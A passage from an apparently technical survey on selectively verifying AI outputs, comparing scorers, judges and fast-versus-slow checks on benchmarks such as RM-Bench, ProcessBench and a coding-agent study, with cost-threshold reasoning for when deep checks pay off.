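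On RM-Bench, a test in which style often makes the worse response look better, the scorer alone was right 68.0% of the time. Sending the 44% of pairs that were most unfamiliar to the scorer to the judge raised this to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for the same number of random pairs. Having the judge decide every pair gave 88.1%. The gap between partial and full judging was wider on the hardest pairs, where partial judging was right 65.3% of the time and full judging 78.9%. Many of the scorer's mistakes were therefore on pairs that were not among the most unfamiliar.

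**Disagreement between checks.** The verifier in *Solve-Detect-Verify* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) first runs several fast checks of a mathematical solution. If enough of them agree on the location of the first error, or that there is none, the system accepts their verdict. Otherwise it runs a smaller number of slow checks with written reasoning. With 128 fast checks and slow ones where needed, it scored a Balanced F1 of 80.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 86.3 for 64 slow checks on every solution. All the fast checks come from the same model, so they can agree on a wrong verdict, in which case no slow check runs. The same team's earlier verifier, *Dyve*, chooses between fast and slow checking for each step, confirming simple steps immediately and analysing complex ones at length.

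Disagreement between several answers to the same question can also help. Hajihashemi and Shen combined the lightweight verifier's score with the share of other answers that agreed with the one being checked, and let the system choose between the two small verifiers. The false-acceptance rate stayed below 20% on all four sets of problems, at a lower cost than SSV with either verifier alone. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the agreement signal from the effect of choosing between verifiers. Agreement is harder to measure for plans than for short answers.

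**Stage of the work.** *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) studied a coding agent on 500 software tasks. At selected steps, the agent proposed five actions and a verifier chose one.

| Steps checked | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost relative to no checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00× |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39× |
| Final steps, as the agent wraps up | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29× |
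| All steps | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32× |

The differences in tasks solved are too small to rank the rules, because each row with checks comes from a single run, and repeated runs without checks varied by more than a percentage point. The difference in compute is clearer, although the figure for the final steps leaves out the compute needed to identify them.

The researchers then trained a small model to score each proposed action and trigger a comparison with alternatives only when the score was low. The agent solved 77.2% of tasks and compared actions at 3.4% of steps, at 1.09 times the original cost, excluding the cost of running the small model. With another agent, the same method raised the share of tasks solved from 72.6% to 74.3%. On a harder subset of the tasks, an agent using one version of the small model solved 67.2% when it compared actions at every step and 72.3% when it did so at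 fewer than 1% of steps.

Extra checking can do harm in mathematics too. In *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), rechecking every answer changed some right answers to wrong ones. Using a rule to recheck only selected answers avoided this. But letting the model think longer on its first attempt could use less compute overall than either kind of checking.

The two-threshold formula implies that a plan is worth accepting without a deep check only if its score is above 1 − c/L, where c is the price of the check and L is the loss from a missed flaw. For a 20-cent check of the $8,000 chair order, the threshold is 0.999975. Hardly any verifier's scores are that reliable, so the system should check the plan whatever its score. If a badly chosen file name costs $1 to fix, the threshold for the same check is 0.80. The researchers used the same weights for every problem, so they did not test their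 policy with stakes that varied from one plan to the next.

A high score from a verifier that can't open sources is a poor reason to skip looking up a citation, but the lookup doesn't have to be a full deep check. In the example with hidden wrong-source errors, suppose each of the 600 high-scoring plans has one citation, and a lightweight judge compares it with the cited page. At the error rates of GPT-5.4-mini in the citation test by Leung and colleagues (18% false rejections and about 14% false acceptances), the judge would flag about 140 of the 600 plans, including about 41 of the 48 with a wrong source. If the system sent the flagged plans to the deep verifier, the false-acceptance rate would fall from 17% to about 5%, and 34% of plans would get a deep check. Raising the threshold for all plans would take about twice as many deep checks to get a similar result. Grouping related claims,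 as the lite version of DeepFact-Eval does, could further reduce the cost of the lookups.

An error in a value that many later steps use can spoil all of them. A system could count how many steps depend on each result and check the most widely used results first. In the chair plan, this would mean confirming the attendance figure before ordering anything. Fixed rules like those in VReAct could first reject plans with broken references. Zhan and colleagues found that many chains of errors begin early in a run, but this doesn't show that counting dependencies is a good way to choose what to check.

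**Error types.** A developer could run SSV separately on different groups of plans, such as those with citations or long chains of dependent steps, and set a target for each group so that a low average error rate doesn't hide a high rate in one of them. But each group needs its own random checks, and the guarantee depends on the number of flawed plans in the group, so it would be weakest for rare errors. The developer would also have to group plans by visible features, such as citations, instead of by error, because the system doesn't know which errors a plan contains until it has checked the plan.
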